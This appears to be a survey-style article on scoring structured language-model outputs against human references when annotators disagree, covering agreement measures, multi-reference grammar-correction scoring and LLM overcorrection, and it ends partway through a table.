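# Evaluating structured outputs from language models when human annotators disagree

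## Structured outputs, similarity scores and agreement between annotators

A structured output has parts and relations that a reader can compare piece by piece. Examples include a parse tree, a filled-in form, a list of corrections to an essay, and a graph of which events in a news story caused which. Researchers usually evaluate a language model's structured output by comparing it with a reference that an annotator (a person who does the task by hand) produced from the same input. The model's score is the similarity between the two.

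Two annotators given the same input and instructions often produce different structures. A model scored against only one of them loses points for its own mistakes and for not matching choices that another competent annotator would have made differently. To separate the two, evaluators need to measure how similar two structures are and how much annotators agree with each other.

### Matching parts and counting them

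Chen, Gantt and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) that many seemingly unrelated similarity scores are computed in the same way. The scorer breaks both outputs into parts, pairs the parts of one with the parts of the other, adds up the similarity of the pairs, and divides by some measure of the outputs' size. The parts are nodes and edges in a graph, fields with their values in a form, and spans (stretches of text with a start and an end) in a marked-up text. Dividing the number of matching parts by the number of parts in the output gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. F1 combines the two and equals twice the number of matching parts divided by the total number of parts in the output and the reference.

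Suppose two annotators read the same short text and draw arrows from causes to effects. Annotator A draws links {1,2,3,4,5} and annotator B draws {1,2,3,6,7,8}, so they share three links. If B's graph is the reference, A's precision is 3/5, A's recall is 3/6, and F1 is 6/11, or 0.55. If A's graph is the reference, precision and recall swap and F1 stays the same. F1 can therefore measure agreement between two annotators when nobody knows which of them is right. Two curators in *RLIMS-P*, a study of a text-mining tool for protein research, measured their agreement on 34 abstracts this way. Jaccard similarity, another common choice, divides the number of shared links by the number of distinct links, which gives 3/8, or 0.38, for these graphs.

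A model that returns exactly B's six links scores 1.0 against B and 0.55 against A, so an evaluator who had hired only A would report that the model is mediocre.

Calculating F1 requires a rule for when two links count as the same. Suppose A's link 4 reads "wages raise inflation" and B's link 6 reads "higher pay raises inflation". If the scorer accepts paraphrases instead of requiring identical wording, the number of matches rises from three to four and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.73, even though the annotations are unchanged.

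Benchmarks differ in how they score fields and match list items. *VAREX* (2026), which tests the extraction of form fields from documents, counts a field as right only if the text is identical after normalisation, but also reports a softer score that gives partial credit for near-misses in spelling. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also reports an exact score and a softer one, based on shared words. For lists, *VAREX* uses the pairing of rows that yields the most matching fields, whatever their order. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compares items position by position, because it treats the order of receipt lines or speaker turns as part of the task. A model that extracts every row correctly but in the wrong order therefore does well under the first rule and badly under the second. *ExtractBench* (2026) uses a language model to pair the items. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language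 Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, compares list items by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and matches each item to the most similar one in the other list. The pairs need not be one-to-one, so two near-duplicate predictions can both earn full credit from a single reference item.

How much the choice of similarity measure matters depends on the items being compared. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, replaced word overlap with embedding similarity when pairing items, and overall F1 changed by less than 0.002 over 9,045 samples and two models. This suggests that the choice matters little for names, dates and titles, which people seldom paraphrase. It is weaker evidence for causal graphs, whose nodes are often phrases in the annotator's own words. *ListQA* also changed only the pairing method, and a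 language model judged whether the paired items were correct in both conditions.

Evaluators also have to decide how much of a part must be right for it to count as a match. Chen and colleagues write the usual rule as a product, so one wrong component reduces the score for the whole part to zero. Suppose A and B both connect interest rates to inflation, but A marks the effect as an increase and B as a decrease. This is a full match if only the connection is scored, but no match if the direction of the effect is scored too. Researchers in dependency parsing, the analysis of which word in a sentence depends on which, have long reported both versions side by side.

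### Correcting for chance

Some matches come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, compares the observed agreement P<sub>o</sub> with the agreement P<sub>e</sub> that two people would reach if each kept their own labelling rates but labelled at random. In the form given by James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

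A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa can be applied to a graph by treating every possible link as a yes-or-no question. The calculation uses four counts, where *a* is the number of links both annotators drew, *b* the number only A drew, *c* the number only B drew, and *d* the number neither drew. In the example, *a* is 3, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, while *d* depends on how many links were possible. If the text mentions five events, there are 20 possible links, counting each direction separately, and *d* is 12. The annotators agree on 15 of the 20 questions (0.75), agreement expected by chance is 0.60, and kappa is 0.38. With the same two drawings, kappa would be 0.52 if the text mentioned ten events, which allow 90 possible links, and 0.54 if it mentioned twenty.

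Kappa is creeping up on F1, and the algebra shows why. Written in the four counts,

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a*+*b*)(*b*+*d*) + (*a*+*c*)(*c*+*d*)]

When *d* is very large, the terms without *d* become negligible. Kappa's numerator approaches 2*ad* and its denominator approaches *d*(2*a*+*b*+*c*), so kappa approaches 2*a*/(2*a*+*b*+*c*), which is F1. *F-measure* (Evans, 2025) demonstrates this convergence with *a* = 227, *b* = 31 and *c* = 50. F1 is 0.849 for these counts, and kappa rises from 0.675 when *d* is 192 towards 0.849 as *d* increases to almost 40,000. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives a limit of the same form for the case where one of the two disagreement counts is zero.

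This is convenient for structured outputs, where *d* is often unknowable because nobody can list all the spans a reader might have marked in a document. If the unmarked possibilities vastly outnumber the marked ones, F1 is close to kappa, and the evaluator need not invent a value for *d*. With a short closed list of candidate links, the two scores differ more, as the kappa of 0.38 and F1 of 0.55 show. Kappa also corrects for chance crudely, using only the number of links each person drew, so agreement on an obvious link counts as much as agreement on an obscure one.

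### Distance functions

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators and tolerates missing answers. For single labels, disagreement is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. To extend alpha to anything richer, the evaluator supplies a distance function, a rule that says how different two outputs are. For trees this can be the number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. For spans it can be the share of text that two markings do not have in common, and for sets of links it can be 1 minus F1 or 1 minus Jaccard similarity.

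Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, calculate D<sub>o</sub> as the average distance between annotations of the same item. D<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between annotations of different items, which stands in for two people answering at random. The distance function therefore has to make sense across items, which rules out some established scores for parse trees that can only compare two analyses of the same sentence.

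Alpha also depends on how much the graphs from different texts differ. With 1 minus F1 as the distance, A and B are 0.45 apart, and we can assume that this is typical of their work on a whole collection of texts. If graphs from different texts have almost nothing in common and are 0.9 apart on average, alpha is about 0.49. If all the texts cover the same subject and everyone keeps drawing the same few links, graphs from different texts might be only 0.6 apart, and alpha falls to 0.24, even though the annotators disagree no more on each text than before.

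*From Variance to Invariance* (Huang, Weinig and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of distance alone can change Krippendorff's alpha for causal graphs. Four annotators with training in economics drew the causes of inflation described in 104 news articles. Under a lenient distance, two graphs count as identical (distance 0) if they share a single link. Under a strict one, they count as completely different (distance 1) unless every link matches. Graph edit distance falls between these two and is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, scaled to the size of the graphs. For the complete graphs, alpha was 0.678 with the lenient distance, 0.320 with edit distance and 0.127 with the strict one. Krippendorff gave 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value, so the same annotations pass with the lenient distance and fail with the other two.

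Huang and colleagues conclude that lenient distances overstate reliability, and recommend reporting several distances. A lenient distance is a poor guide to whether one annotator's graph could replace another's, but a strict distance is also misleading, because it treats a graph with one extra link like a graph about a different subject.

### Agreement on complex annotations

Braylan and colleagues asked whether alpha means the same thing across complex tasks. They compared seven tasks: vectors of emotion scores for headlines, Japanese-to-English translations, boxes around objects in images, named entities in news text, keypoints marking body positions in images, syntactic parse trees, and ranked lists. The annotations were made by people for the first four tasks and simulated for the last three. For each task, they computed alpha with two to five distance functions.

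Braylan and colleagues regarded most of the datasets as reliable, yet even with the most favourable distance function for each task, alpha ranged from 0.21 for the emotion vectors to 0.88 for the parse trees. This is because alpha compares two averages, the average distance within items and the average distance between items. They drew two hypothetical datasets with the same pair of averages, and therefore the same alpha of 0.33. In one, the distances scatter so widely that the within-item and between-item groups overlap heavily. In the other, the distances cluster tightly and the groups hardly overlap, so almost any two annotations of the same item are visibly closer than chance.

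They propose two measures that use the whole distribution of distances. The KS measure, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of within-item and between-item distances. It is used to choose a distance function, since a better function separates the two groups more. The second measure, sigma, measures agreement under the chosen function. It is the share of within-item distances so small that fewer than 5 percent of between-item distances are smaller. Sigma is 0.26 and 0.98 for the two hypothetical datasets.

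| Task | Distance function | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Levenshtein (word edits) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Translations | BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Translations | GLEU (BLEU adapted to single sentences) | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Translations | BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Image boxes | Difference in number of boxes | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
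| Image boxes | L2 (distance between corners) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Image boxes | IoU (overlapping area) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Image boxes | GIoU (refined overlap) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

In these results from Braylan and colleagues, alpha ranks crude word edits above two measures designed for translation, and corner distance above overlapping area. KS ranks the functions in the order that translation and vision researchers had already reached by other means. This is the main evidence for KS, and it is decent, though it only shows agreement with received opinion on a handful of tasks.

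Sigma is easier to interpret than alpha, but it is a modest measure. Braylan and colleagues call it a lower bound on how much of the data differs from chance, and say that a low value is a reason to investigate the data, not to discard it. A high value needs the same care. If graphs drawn from different texts share almost no links, then A and B, with three links in common, count as clearly better than chance under sigma, even though A's graph lacks half of B's links. Sigma can establish that two people were reading the same text, but not that they agree closely enough for one of them to serve as the reference.

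James's guide, published four years later, bases the choice of measure on the kind of answer annotators give, how many annotators there are, whether some answers are missing, and whether chance agreement is a concern. It describes pairwise F1 for spans, and points to gamma for tasks in which annotators also decide how many units there are and where they lie. Gamma first finds the best alignment between the annotators' units and then corrects for chance. James insists that F1, gamma and the other structured measures have no standard scale. The familiar verbal grades ("moderate", "substantial") belong to kappa-type measures of single labels, and are not generally accepted even there. An F1 of 0.55 between A and B is therefore useful mainly in comparison with another F1 from the same task with the same matching rule. James also asks for confidence intervals, and warns against treating human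 agreement as a hard ceiling on a model's score.

Annotators can agree closely on a reference that leaves out relevant information. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications and draws on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. One of the researchers was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions made it hard to say whether an exchange contained one instance or three, so the team enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement. A stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times could then count once, although the researcher pointed out that repetition affects how listeners hear it. Huang and colleagues faced a milder version of this trade-off. Restricting the graphs to direct causes of inflation raised alpha under edit distance from 0.320 to 0.441 but removed indirect causes from the comparison.

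### Why annotators differ

Links 4 to 8, each drawn by only one annotator, could have three explanations. The annotators may have made mistakes, with B skipping the sentence that states links 4 and 5 and A overlooking the paragraph with the other three. The instructions may not have said whether to draw an indirect cause as well as the steps in between, so each annotator decided independently. Or the text may be ambiguous. If it says that prices rose "as the strike dragged on", one careful reader could take the phrase to mean why they rose and another to mean when they rose. F1 is 6/11 under any of these explanations or any mixture of them.

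The division of disagreement into slips, unclear instructions and several valid answers is essentially an old one. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) traces a similar division to 2015 work by Aroyo and Welty, which placed the sources of disagreement in the content, the guidelines and the annotator. Harvey and colleagues use five categories, which include instructions that leave the answer open, data that leave it open, answers that depend on personal values, and annotation by the wrong kind of person. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between systematic and random variation, a distinction that cuts across such categories.

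Each category calls for a different action. Slips call for retraining or a second check. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and retraining people on them achieves little. When the text supports two readings, pressing annotators towards one produces agreement but loses a valid answer. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of annotation managers who always treated low agreement as error, so they rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay for it. Widespread disagreement more probably meant that the task was unclear or impossible.

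The mix of causes behind disagreements varies a great deal, and it can't be inferred from a high agreement score. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements about named entities in three datasets into ambiguous text, guideline changes, and annotator error. Error accounted for 10.5 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 67.2 percent in the Bavarian one, where agreement on spans was above 85 percent. The sorting also depends on the annotation guidelines. A disagreement over whether a supermarket named as a destination is a place or an organisation counts as annotator error under the Bavarian guideline, but would count as a guideline change in the English data.

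In a structured output, one difference in interpretation can produce differences in many parts. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked native speakers of six languages to describe what Reddit comments imply, using linked questions about what the comment claims, about whom, and with what attitude. An annotator's early answers determine whether they reach the later questions. When Schouten and colleagues examined apparent disagreements, they found that many were defensible alternative interpretations. In the causal example, B's links 6, 7 and 8 could all follow from one decision to treat the strike as a cause with three effects, in which case F1 counts a single difference of opinion as three mismatches.

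Separating the sources of disagreement requires annotators to answer the same item more than once. A slip is a plausible explanation when an annotator's two answers differ, but not when two annotators each repeat their own answer and still disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which only 56 reported such a repeat measurement.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turned the idea into a statistical model in which an observed label depends on a shared meaning of the item, the annotator's own stable reading of it, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, and momentary lapses. They fitted versions of the model to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their answers, and two months later reviewed the pooled answers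 without knowing whose they were. The odds of an "error" were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others when the consensus label was the standard. Part of that difference arises because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations itself. When the standard was each annotator's own later verdict, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items, so people were, if anything, more likely to stand by their answers on the items where they departed most from the consensus.

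VariErr has single labels, and none of these studies had annotators draw the same graphs twice. The model also has no term for instructions, so an annotator who reads a vague rule the same way every time looks the same in the data as one with a considered interpretation of the text. The practical test is to change the rule and see whether the disagreement goes away. In a pilot study by Huang and colleagues, annotators kept confusing the category "Pent-up Demand" with a residual category for other kinds of demand. The team discussed the cases and revised the guideline, but did not measure how much of the disagreement the revision removed.

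## Essays corrected by ten people

Grammar correction produces one of the simplest structured outputs, a list of edits, each with a position in the text, a replacement and usually an error category. CoNLL-2014, a competition for grammar-correction systems, had two annotators correct 50 student essays. In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) added corrections of the same essays by eight more people (Bryant and seven freelancers) to measure how much a system's score depends on who wrote the reference corrections.

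Twenty-five students at the National University of Singapore, none of them native speakers of English, wrote the essays, which contain 1,312 sentences. The ten annotators were native speakers of British English, many with a background in teaching, proofreading or linguistics. For each error, they marked the shortest stretch of text that contained it, typed a replacement and chose one of 28 categories. The freelancers received feedback on their first two essays, mostly about the tool and the categories. Bryant and Ng wanted to preserve each person's habits, so they avoided telling anyone what to correct unless that person had missed an obvious error.

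The number of edits ranged from 2,391 by A7 to 5,560 by A1. The competition's two official annotators were A7 and A3 (3,317 edits), so the competition had scored its systems against two annotators who made relatively few edits. A1 recorded 431 pronoun-form errors, while no other annotator recorded more than 83.

### One sentence, ten corrections

In a sentence from one essay, a student argues that people should tell their relatives about the result of a genetic test. The ten annotators changed three phrases in that sentence, and no two produced the same version.

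| Annotator | "To put it in the nutshell" | "have the obligation" | "the genetic testing result" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | To put it in a nutshell | be obliged | their genetic test results |
| A2 | In a nutshell | have an obligation | no change |
| A3 | In summary | no change | no change |
| A4 | In a nutshell | be obligated | no change |
| A5 | To put it in a nutshell | be obligated | the genetic testing results |
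| A6 | no change | have an obligation | their genetic test results |
| A7 | To put it in a nutshell | no change | no change |
| A8 | To put it in a nutshell | be obligated | no change |
| A9 | To put it in a nutshell | no change | the genetic test result |
| A10 | To put it in a nutshell | no change | the genetic test results |

The ten people agreed more than a comparison of whole sentences would show. Eight replaced "the nutshell" with "a nutshell", and half left "testing result" alone. They disagreed mostly about how much to fix. Bryant and Ng suggest that A6 either tolerated the odd idiom or overlooked it, and we can't tell which from the data. The instructions let each person decide how awkward a phrase must be to count as an error, so some of the spread between 2,391 and 5,560 edits probably comes from the instructions rather than from the English language.

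Bryant and Ng conclude that agreement statistics such as kappa suit this task badly because they count two different valid corrections as a disagreement. The two instead calculate F0.5 scores between people, but the objection applies equally to those scores, which also measure agreement and require an exact match.

### One annotator as the reference

F0.5 can be written with three counts. If the system makes *s* edits, the annotator makes *r*, and *m* of them match,

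F0.5 = 1.25*m* / (*s* + 0.25*r*)

The score gives the annotator's edits a quarter of the weight of the system's, so an unwanted edit lowers the score more than a missed one. Researchers prefer this weighting because a wrong correction harms a learner more than a missing one.

Bryant and Ng scored the output of CAMB, the winning system of the competition, against each annotator separately. These are three of the ten results, in percent:

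| Reference | Edits by annotator | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A7 | 2,391 | 24.96 | 19.62 | 23.67 |
| A3 | 3,317 | 35.22 | 20.29 | 30.70 |
| A1 | 5,560 | 39.64 | 14.06 | 29.06 |

CAMB's output was the same in every row. The percentages imply that it contained roughly 1,900 edits, of which about 470 matched A7's and about 780 matched A1's. CAMB changed many phrases that A7 left alone, and each of those changes counted as a false correction, which lowered precision. A1 supplied more edits for CAMB to match, so precision was higher. But A1's list was more than twice as long as A7's and yielded only two-thirds more matches, so recall was lower. Because F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall, CAMB scored lower against A7 than against A1.

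The number of edits only partly explains the differences in score. A8 made 3,286 edits, almost as many as A3, yet CAMB scored only 25.48 against A8. The two annotators made different kinds of edits. A8 made 733 spelling and punctuation edits, while A3 made 493. An evaluator who hired A3 would have reported a score about five points higher than one who hired A8, and neither would have had any sign of a problem.

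Unlike F1, F0.5 also depends on which annotator is treated as the reference. If the same edits match in both directions, A7 scored against A1 gets about 1.6 times the score of A1 scored against A7, because A1's longer list of edits counts in full in the denominator only when A1 is being tested. An F0.5 between two annotators therefore means little unless it covers both directions.

### Best-match scoring with several references

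With more than one reference, the competition's scorer (MaxMatch, or M²) calculates F0.5 for each sentence against each annotator's version and keeps the highest. It does not merge the versions. Bryant and Ng used it to score people in the same way as systems. Let A be the set of ten annotators, X a group of them who serve as references, and *f*(*a*, X) the score of annotator *a* against that group. The average score of the people left out is

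g(X) = [1 / (|A| − |X|)] × Σ *f*(*a*, X), summed over every *a* in A but not in X

For example, with A2 to A8 as references, the scorer tests A1, A9 and A10 and averages their scores. There are 120 ways to choose seven references from ten people, and the human score for seven references, h<sub>7</sub>, is the average of g(X) over all 120. In general, h<sub>i</sub> is the average over all groups of size *i*, and a system's score s<sub>i</sub> is its average over the same groups. Every annotator serves as a reference in some groups and is scored in others, so no single person's habits determine the result.

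| References | People | CAMB | CUUI | AMU | CAMB as share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.91 | 28.22 | 26.76 | 24.20 | 61.5% |
| 2 | 56.68 | 37.77 | 36.04 | 33.47 | 66.6% |
| 3 | 61.83 | 42.68 | 40.76 | 38.35 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 67.33 | 48.17 | 45.94 | 43.84 | 71.5% |
| 7 | 70.45 | 51.34 | 48.94 | 47.06 | 72.9% |
| 9 | 72.58 | 53.47 | 50.99 | 49.28 | 73.7% |

CUUI and AMU are the two other leading systems from the competition. All four scores rise by about 25 points between one reference and nine, with most of the increase coming from the first few added references. Even with nine references per sentence, people scored below 75 percent.

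How closely people matched depended on the kind of error. With nine references they reached almost 90 percent on noun number and subject-verb agreement, where the correction usually adds or removes an "s". They did much worse on word choice, word order and conjunctions, which allow many different repairs.

Adding annotators raises the scores for two reasons, which the method does not separate. A new annotator may contribute a valid correction that the others did not think of, which is the reason for adding more. But a careless annotator can also raise the score, and can never lower it, because the scorer keeps only the best match for each sentence. If one annotator in nine overlooks every error in a sentence, a system that changes nothing matches that annotator's reference perfectly.

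The scorer does not mix references, so it can penalize a combination of edits even when each edit is in the data. Suppose a system takes "In summary" from A3 and "test results" from A10. If each changed phrase counts as one edit, one of the system's two edits matches A10, who made two edits, for an F0.5 of 50. One also matches A3, who made only one edit, for an F0.5 of 56. The system's highest possible score is therefore 56, although a human annotator made each change and the two changes fit together.

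### The system-to-human ratio

Bryant and Ng proposed dividing a system's score by the human score, which they treated as an upper bound. With nine references, the ratios are 74 percent for CAMB, 70 percent for CUUI and 68 percent for AMU. Bryant and Ng describe CAMB as performing "73% as reliably as a human".

Readers who see an F0.5 of 53 are likely to compare it with 100, which no annotator came near, and the ratio corrects this misreading. But the ratio is an unstable measure of reliability. From two references upwards, CAMB trails people by an almost constant 19 points, while its ratio climbs from 67 to 74 percent because both scores are rising, so the climb doesn't show that the system has become more like a person. The ratio is meaningful only alongside the number of references, and even then it doesn't measure the share of CAMB's corrections that a teacher would accept.

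In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (2018), Choshen and Abend argued that missing references do not lower every system's score by the same factor, so no division can undo the effect. A system that attempts to correct word choice loses much more than one that only repairs errors with one obvious correction.

Their argument can be put as a bet. A system suspects that a phrase is wrong. Leaving it alone matches the reference if the suspicion is mistaken, which has probability 1 − p<sub>detect</sub>. Changing it matches only if the system finds a valid correction (p<sub>correct</sub>) and the references happen to include that correction (p<sub>coverage</sub>). The system does better by leaving the phrase alone whenever

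p<sub>correct</sub> × p<sub>coverage</sub> < 1 − p<sub>detect</sub>

Suppose a system is 70 percent sure that a phrase contains an error and has a 60 percent chance of producing a valid correction, and the references cover 40 percent of valid corrections. Changing the phrase will match a reference 24 percent of the time, while leaving it alone will match 30 percent of the time, so developers who tune for the score will teach the system to leave a probable error in place. F0.5 strengthens this incentive because it penalises false corrections more heavily than missed errors.

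Qorib and Ng (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, repeated the nine-reference test with two newer systems, T5 and GECToR, which scored 78.63 and 80.91, or 108 and 111 percent of the human score of 72.58. But even with nine references to match, T5 scored zero on 9.1 percent of the sentences and GECToR on 12.8 percent. On another benchmark, GECToR left "The first place was gotting by us" unchanged. Qorib and Ng concluded that the systems had not outperformed people in practice.

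### Valid edits that nobody made

Choshen and Abend's estimates suggest that ten people write only a small fraction of a sentence's valid corrections, which limits how much adding annotators can help. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same competition data, then used a statistical method to infer the unseen corrections from the observed ones. They estimated that the average sentence had about 1,351 different corrections. About nine of these had a probability of at least 1 percent each and together made up 58 percent of what people would write. Most of the rest were very rare.

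The long tail of rare corrections could consist of bad ones, so Choshen and Abend had three more annotators judge whether the crowd's corrections were valid. These annotators accepted even the rarest corrections 78 percent of the time. The figure of 1,351 therefore includes a fair amount of noise, but there are still far too many valid corrections for any affordable set of references to cover. With 20 references, a hypothetical corrector that always produced a valid human correction would exactly match one of them only about half the time. With two references, it would get an F0.5 of 42.

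Choshen and Abend noted that two systems of the time already scored above the human score of 42. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 56.68 against two references on the full essays. The human score depends on who writes the corrections and which sentences they correct.

In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?* (2021), Rozovskaya and Roth addressed the missing references by having annotators write new ones after seeing the system's output. The annotators made the fewest changes that would turn each output into a correct sentence with the original meaning, and the result served as the reference. For a student's "the actors had a great performance", the ordinary reference had "gave a great performance", while one of the system's lower-ranked outputs had "performed very well". That output needed no changes, so it counted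 as entirely correct under the new reference.

On 100 sentences from BEA-2019, another essay benchmark, the number of correct edits in the system's top output rose from 84 to 114 out of 125, and F0.5 rose from 58.4 to 77.8. For the tenth-ranked output, which contained more adventurous edits, F0.5 rose from 34.9 to 71.3. So the ordinary reference had exaggerated the difference between cautious and adventurous corrections. The new scores are probably somewhat generous, since one person corrected all the English outputs in each dataset, and a reader who starts from a fluent sentence may overlook problems. They also can't be compared with the human score of 72.58, because a competent person's correction would also need few repairs and would score higher if evaluated the same way.

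### Language models that edit too much

Current language models worsen the problem because they tend to rewrite. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, on the BEA-2019 development essays. When told only to fix all errors, the models found many of the reference's edits but added so many others that precision was often below 45 percent. For six of the models, an instruction to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points but lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

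The study's best prompt brought Gemini 3.1-Pro to a score of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test essays, within 0.38 points of the best single model trained specifically for the task. To find this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed one revision at a time, with occasional guidance from a researcher, and kept a revision only if it raised F0.5 on the development essays. Putting several sentences into one request also helped, because the models then changed fewer words. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching models when the annotators who wrote the reference corrections would have left a sentence unchanged.

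Raising precision can greatly reduce recall. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, sampled eight corrections of each sentence from one model and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. On website text with few errors, Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose from 19.8 to 37.9 percent and its recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1 percent. Its F0.5 rose by 14 points even though it now missed two-thirds of the reference's edits.

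This may well be an improvement for a teaching tool that should leave a student's phrasing intact. But the score can't establish that the discarded edits were wrong. Somebody has to check that by examining the edits that match no reference.

### Judging the unmatched edits

Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two other language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether GPT-4o's version was better, the reference was better, or both were equally valid. The two models agreed in 64 percent of cases, and two people who did not know which system had produced the text settled the rest. Overall, GPT-4o's version was judged better in 35.6 percent of cases, the reference was judged better in 26.2 percent, and the two were judged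 equally valid in 38.2 percent.

On this evidence, about three-quarters of the differences that lowered the model's score were no worse than what the annotator had written. The reported percentages also imply that the people called roughly two-thirds of their cases equally valid, while the language models did so in only about a fifth of the cases where they agreed. The language models' preference for the GPT-4o version may partly reflect a bias toward the kind of prose language models write, though their verdicts matched those of human experts 82 percent of the time (kappa 0.72).

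The result may not hold for models that haven't been fine-tuned. Labib and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on corrections from the same benchmark, which raised its F0.5 from 45.9 to 66.0, and judged only the fine-tuned version. A model without that training makes many more unmatched edits, and the share of those that are valid could be quite different.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, judged each edit separately. For each unmatched edit, they built a pair of sentences that differed only in that edit and otherwise matched the reference. A valid edit had to be grammatical, preserve the meaning and make the sentence more fluent. They assembled 2,797 such pairs, using expert labels or existing references as the standard. Three language models, each revising the previous one's verdict, agreed with the standard on 91 percent of the pairs. A much smaller classifier trained on their verdicts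 agreed on 79 percent, and 85 percent of the edits it classified as valid were valid.

Zhan and colleagues then rescored systems with the small classifier, counting an unmatched edit as correct if the classifier accepted it. This in effect adds references without anyone writing them. Their full measure also has a separate penalty for changing text that was already correct, and a score for fluency.

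Other researchers have since tested this measure against human preferences. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used SEEDA, a collection of human judgements on the output of twelve correction systems, with two optional sets of fluent rewrites. They compared each measure's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. For ERRANT, the standard tool for counting matched edits, the correlation was 0.39 on the twelve systems and −0.58 when the rewrites were included. For the measure by Zhan and colleagues, it was 0.97 and 0.95.

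Adding two entries to a list of twelve should not reverse a good measure. The drop is so large because people liked the rewrites and the references did not contain them. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that on individual pairs of corrections, the M² scorer picked the one people preferred 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 picked it 83 percent of the time without any reference, and a small model that Wu and colleagues trained on other judgements from the same collection picked it 84 percent of the time.

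These judges do less well when both candidates are rewrites. Ryu and colleagues' own judge, which also works without references, agreed with people on 58 percent of these pairs, compared with 73 percent when one candidate was a rewrite and the other a conventional correction. It is better at identifying an acceptable rewrite than at choosing between two, which is what comparing current language models requires.

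Many of the human annotators' edits also fail a strict standard of validity. To train their classifier, Zhan and colleagues took 12,416 edits from the extra references that Bryant and Ng had collected, and their three language models accepted only 5,786 (47 percent). The standard is strict enough to reject a plain change of synonym, and an edit that suited its author's version may clash with a sentence that someone else corrected. Even so, by the experts' labels, at most 624 of the 1,118 edits they checked from this source were valid. An evaluator who uses such a judge to accept a model's unmatched edits has to apply it to the human corrections too, or the model will be judged more leniently than the people it is compared with.

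## Systems that agree with annotators more than annotators agree with each other

Evaluators often treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a system can reach. Resnik and Lin (2010), in the handbook chapter *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, illustrated the idea with WordNet, a lexical database that divides word senses so finely that making something cooler and becoming cooler are separate senses of "chill". People who tagged text with WordNet senses agreed only 75 percent of the time. Resnik and Lin asked whether anyone could expect an algorithm to match the human tags 95 percent of the time, and gave this doubt as the reason researchers regard human agreement as the upper bound on automatic performance. Taken literally, the claim is that a system can never agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. A system that reaches human agreement could then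 not score any higher on that dataset.

The chapter also quotes an older, more modest claim by Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), who assumed in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* that disagreement between judges limits how well anyone can measure a program's performance. They too called this an upper bound on performance, which made the two claims easy to confuse. A score above human agreement should never occur if the limit is on performance, but is only hard to interpret if the limit is on measurement.

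### Twenty counterexamples

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for evidence behind the stronger claim. They searched the literature themselves and commissioned a professional search service. They collected six explicit statements of the ceiling, but neither search found a source that established it.

The search service then looked for systems that had scored above human agreement. It examined about 100 papers and kept six, which contained 20 such systems. Boguslav and Cohen compared these systems with others that had stayed below human agreement:

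| Systems | Median human agreement | Median system score | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above human agreement | 0.75 | 0.836 | 0.81 |
| Below human agreement | 0.76 | 0.587 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.638 | 0.51 |

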